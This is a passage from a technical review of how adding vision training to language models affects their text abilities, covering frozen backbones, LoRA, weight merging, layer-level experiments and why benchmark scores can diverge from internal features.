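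The balance also depends on how the loss weights long and short answers. Suppose one answer has 4 tokens and another has 400. Counting every token equally gives the long answer 100 times the weight of the short one, while counting every answer equally gives them the same weight. Qwen3-VL's developers chose a compromise based on the square root of length. Dividing each answer's summed loss by the square root of its length would give the long answer ten times the weight of the short one.

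Three studies of models trained on text and images from scratch suggest that training on images need not harm text ability if the model still gets enough text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) kept the text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, and the larger models became better at spatial reasoning in text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also found little effect on text prediction. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), models trained with visual content had similar average text scores to matched models trained without it, but did better at coding and commonsense reasoning. Unlike a text-only model that is later trained on images, these models had no earlier abilities to forget.

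Freezing the backbone prevents forgetting altogether, but in LLaVA-type models it leaves most of the adaptation to a small projector. Another design adds new layers through which the text positions can read the image:

$$x \leftarrow x + g \cdot \mathrm{CrossAttention}(x, V).$$

Here $V$ is the set of image vectors and $g$ is a gate. Without an image, the gate is closed and the model is identical to its backbone. Dai and colleagues tested how much freezing the backbone reduces performance in NVLM-X, which uses this design. At 72 billion parameters, the frozen version did as well as the trained one on VQAv2 (85.3% vs. 85.2%), but scored lower on questions about charts (76.2% vs. 82.9%) and on OCRBench (722 vs. 828).

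A related approach gives visual tokens their own weights inside each layer. Text tokens continue to use the original weights, so if those stay frozen, the answers to plain text questions cannot change. Wings separates the two only partly. It adds two small attention modules to each layer, one that reads from the image and one that reads from the text, and a router sets how much each contributes. Its training also updates the backbone, but in small steps. Zhang and colleagues found that a low learning rate alone preserved text ability but worsened performance on image questions, so the small steps may explain part of Wings's success.

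Low-rank updates (LoRA) limit how training can change a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

LoRA keeps $W$ frozen and trains only the narrow matrices $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, 0.8% as many as $W$. The update can respond to only 16 directions of the input, which leaves less room for unwanted changes, but it still applies to text. With Qwen1.5 and a CLIP encoder, MMLU fell to 59.7% with LoRA and to 50.8% with full training. The LoRA version scored lower on the MMBench image test, at 62.8% compared with 66.1%. With Vicuna, LoRA lowered MMLU more than full training did.

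### Merging weights, and what it suggests about layers

Merging needs no further training. To recover lost text ability, developers can move the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ returns its backbone to the base model. Researchers hope that some value in between will keep most of the visual ability and restore the text ability. Choi and colleagues tried several merging methods, but none recovered the lost performance in the settings they tested.

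Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, used merging to add an ability instead. They took a vision-language model and a text-only model trained on mathematics, both descended from the same base model, and combined their changes:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{vision}} + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_{\text{maths}},$$

where each $\tau$ is the difference between a trained model and the base. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and a mathematics model called Dart-Prop, LLaVA-NeXT-8B improved from 25.4% to 28.9% on the mathematical questions in MathVista, a test with images. Its score on general questions fell from 51.7% to 48.7%. A similar merge raised another mathematics score from 25.9% to 32.0% when the text contained most of the problem, but only from 16.0% to 17.4% when the whole problem was in the picture. The merge seems to have improved reasoning much more than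 perception.

Chen and colleagues then replaced LLaVA's weights with the original LLaMA weights, one layer at a time. The model did worse on general image questions, especially when the replaced layer was early, but better on mathematical ones. When they instead put LLaVA's weights into the merged model, replacing layers from about layer 5 onwards made it worse at mathematical questions. They conclude that perception lies mainly in the early layers and reasoning in the middle and late ones.

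This division is loose. A change to an early layer affects the input of every later layer, so it could do more damage than a change to a later layer even if perception were spread evenly. When Chen and colleagues disabled whole layers, the early and middle ones mattered most for both types of question. After merging, nearly every layer contributed to mathematics. In other experiments, visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 could skip the first layers without harm after further training. The early layers may therefore matter mainly for moving information from the image into the question's tokens, rather than for processing the visual tokens.

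### Better use of unchanged knowledge

Visual training can also improve answers to text questions. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) studied knowledge of categories, such as the fact that a dog is a mammal. They compared seven vision-language models with their text-only backbones. They call each model and its backbone a minimal pair because the two differ mainly in visual training.

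The researchers turned scenes from GQA into written descriptions. If a description mentioned a dog, the question might ask whether there were any mammals. Each question came with four others that named a wrong category, such as fruit. The model had to answer all five correctly, which random yes-or-no guesses would do about 3% of the time.

All of the seven vision-language models except LLaVA-1.5 did better than their backbones. Most scored close to chance without the description, so they had not simply memorised GQA's answers. Three of the models had trained on GQA, so familiarity with this type of question could still have helped. However, Qwen2.5-VL showed the clearest improvement, and Qin and colleagues list it as not having trained on GQA.

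To test the knowledge itself, the researchers asked the models direct questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" Most vision-language models scored about the same as their backbones. The researchers also measured how similar each model's output vectors were for many pairs of concepts. These similarities correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 between each vision-language model and its backbone, and both models matched the WordNet hierarchy about equally well. Visual training did not bring words for related categories closer together in the input embeddings.

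The Qwen2.5 models differed when they processed a full question. In the vision-language model, the similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question better predicted a correct answer. Its final representations also more cleanly separated questions with a true category from those with a false one. Qin and colleagues conclude that visual training left the knowledge largely unchanged but helped the model apply it.

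The evidence that the model's knowledge is unchanged comes from direct questions and from the vectors at its input and output. It does not cover the middle layers, where most of LLaVA-MORE's adapted features are. Dai and colleagues also describe Meta's larger Llama vision models as having frozen backbones. If the same is true of the smaller vision models in this study's two Llama pairs, visual training cannot explain any difference in the pairs' answers to plain text.

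Qin and colleagues also tested whether the improvement comes from seeing what members of a category have in common. Visual similarity between a thing and its category predicted accuracy more strongly in Qwen2.5-VL (slope 0.52, standard error 0.19) than in its text-only backbone (0.23, standard error 0.17). This explanation remains tentative because the difference between the slopes is little more than its standard error, if we treat the slopes as independent.

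### Why scores and features can come apart

A benchmark score can stay nearly the same while many individual results change. InternVL3.5 lost only 1.8 points on IFEval, but 76 prompts changed between pass and fail. Even if every answer stayed the same, the model could have reached them through different features. Most features at PaliGemma 2's text positions stayed close to their old directions, and directions from text-only models can still steer it, but its answers to text questions could be worse than before.

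A lower score can come from the form of an answer. On a test that extracts answers by rule, the score is roughly

$$P(\text{correct}) \times P(\text{readable} \mid \text{correct}).$$

A model's score can fall with no loss of knowledge if the grader can read fewer of its answers. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the share of its correct answers that the grader can read falls from 98% to 85%, its score falls from 88% to 77%. Choi and colleagues found formatting failures of this kind, such as an answer that should have read "My answer is maybe" but stopped after "My answer". They also found that scores on knowledge tests held up much better. But formatting may not explain all of the losses, because Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3 points on GSM8K even with a flexible rule for finding the answer.

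The choice of training data can move scores in either direction. LLaVA-OneVision lost 10.5 points on MATH and NVLM-D gained 13.4, although both started from the same backbone and learned from images, so images alone cannot explain the difference. The control suggested for the dictionary comparisons trains one copy of a base model on pictures and another on written descriptions. Researchers could also use it to connect scores with features, by checking whether the copy trained on pictures fails on the text prompts where its features have changed most.
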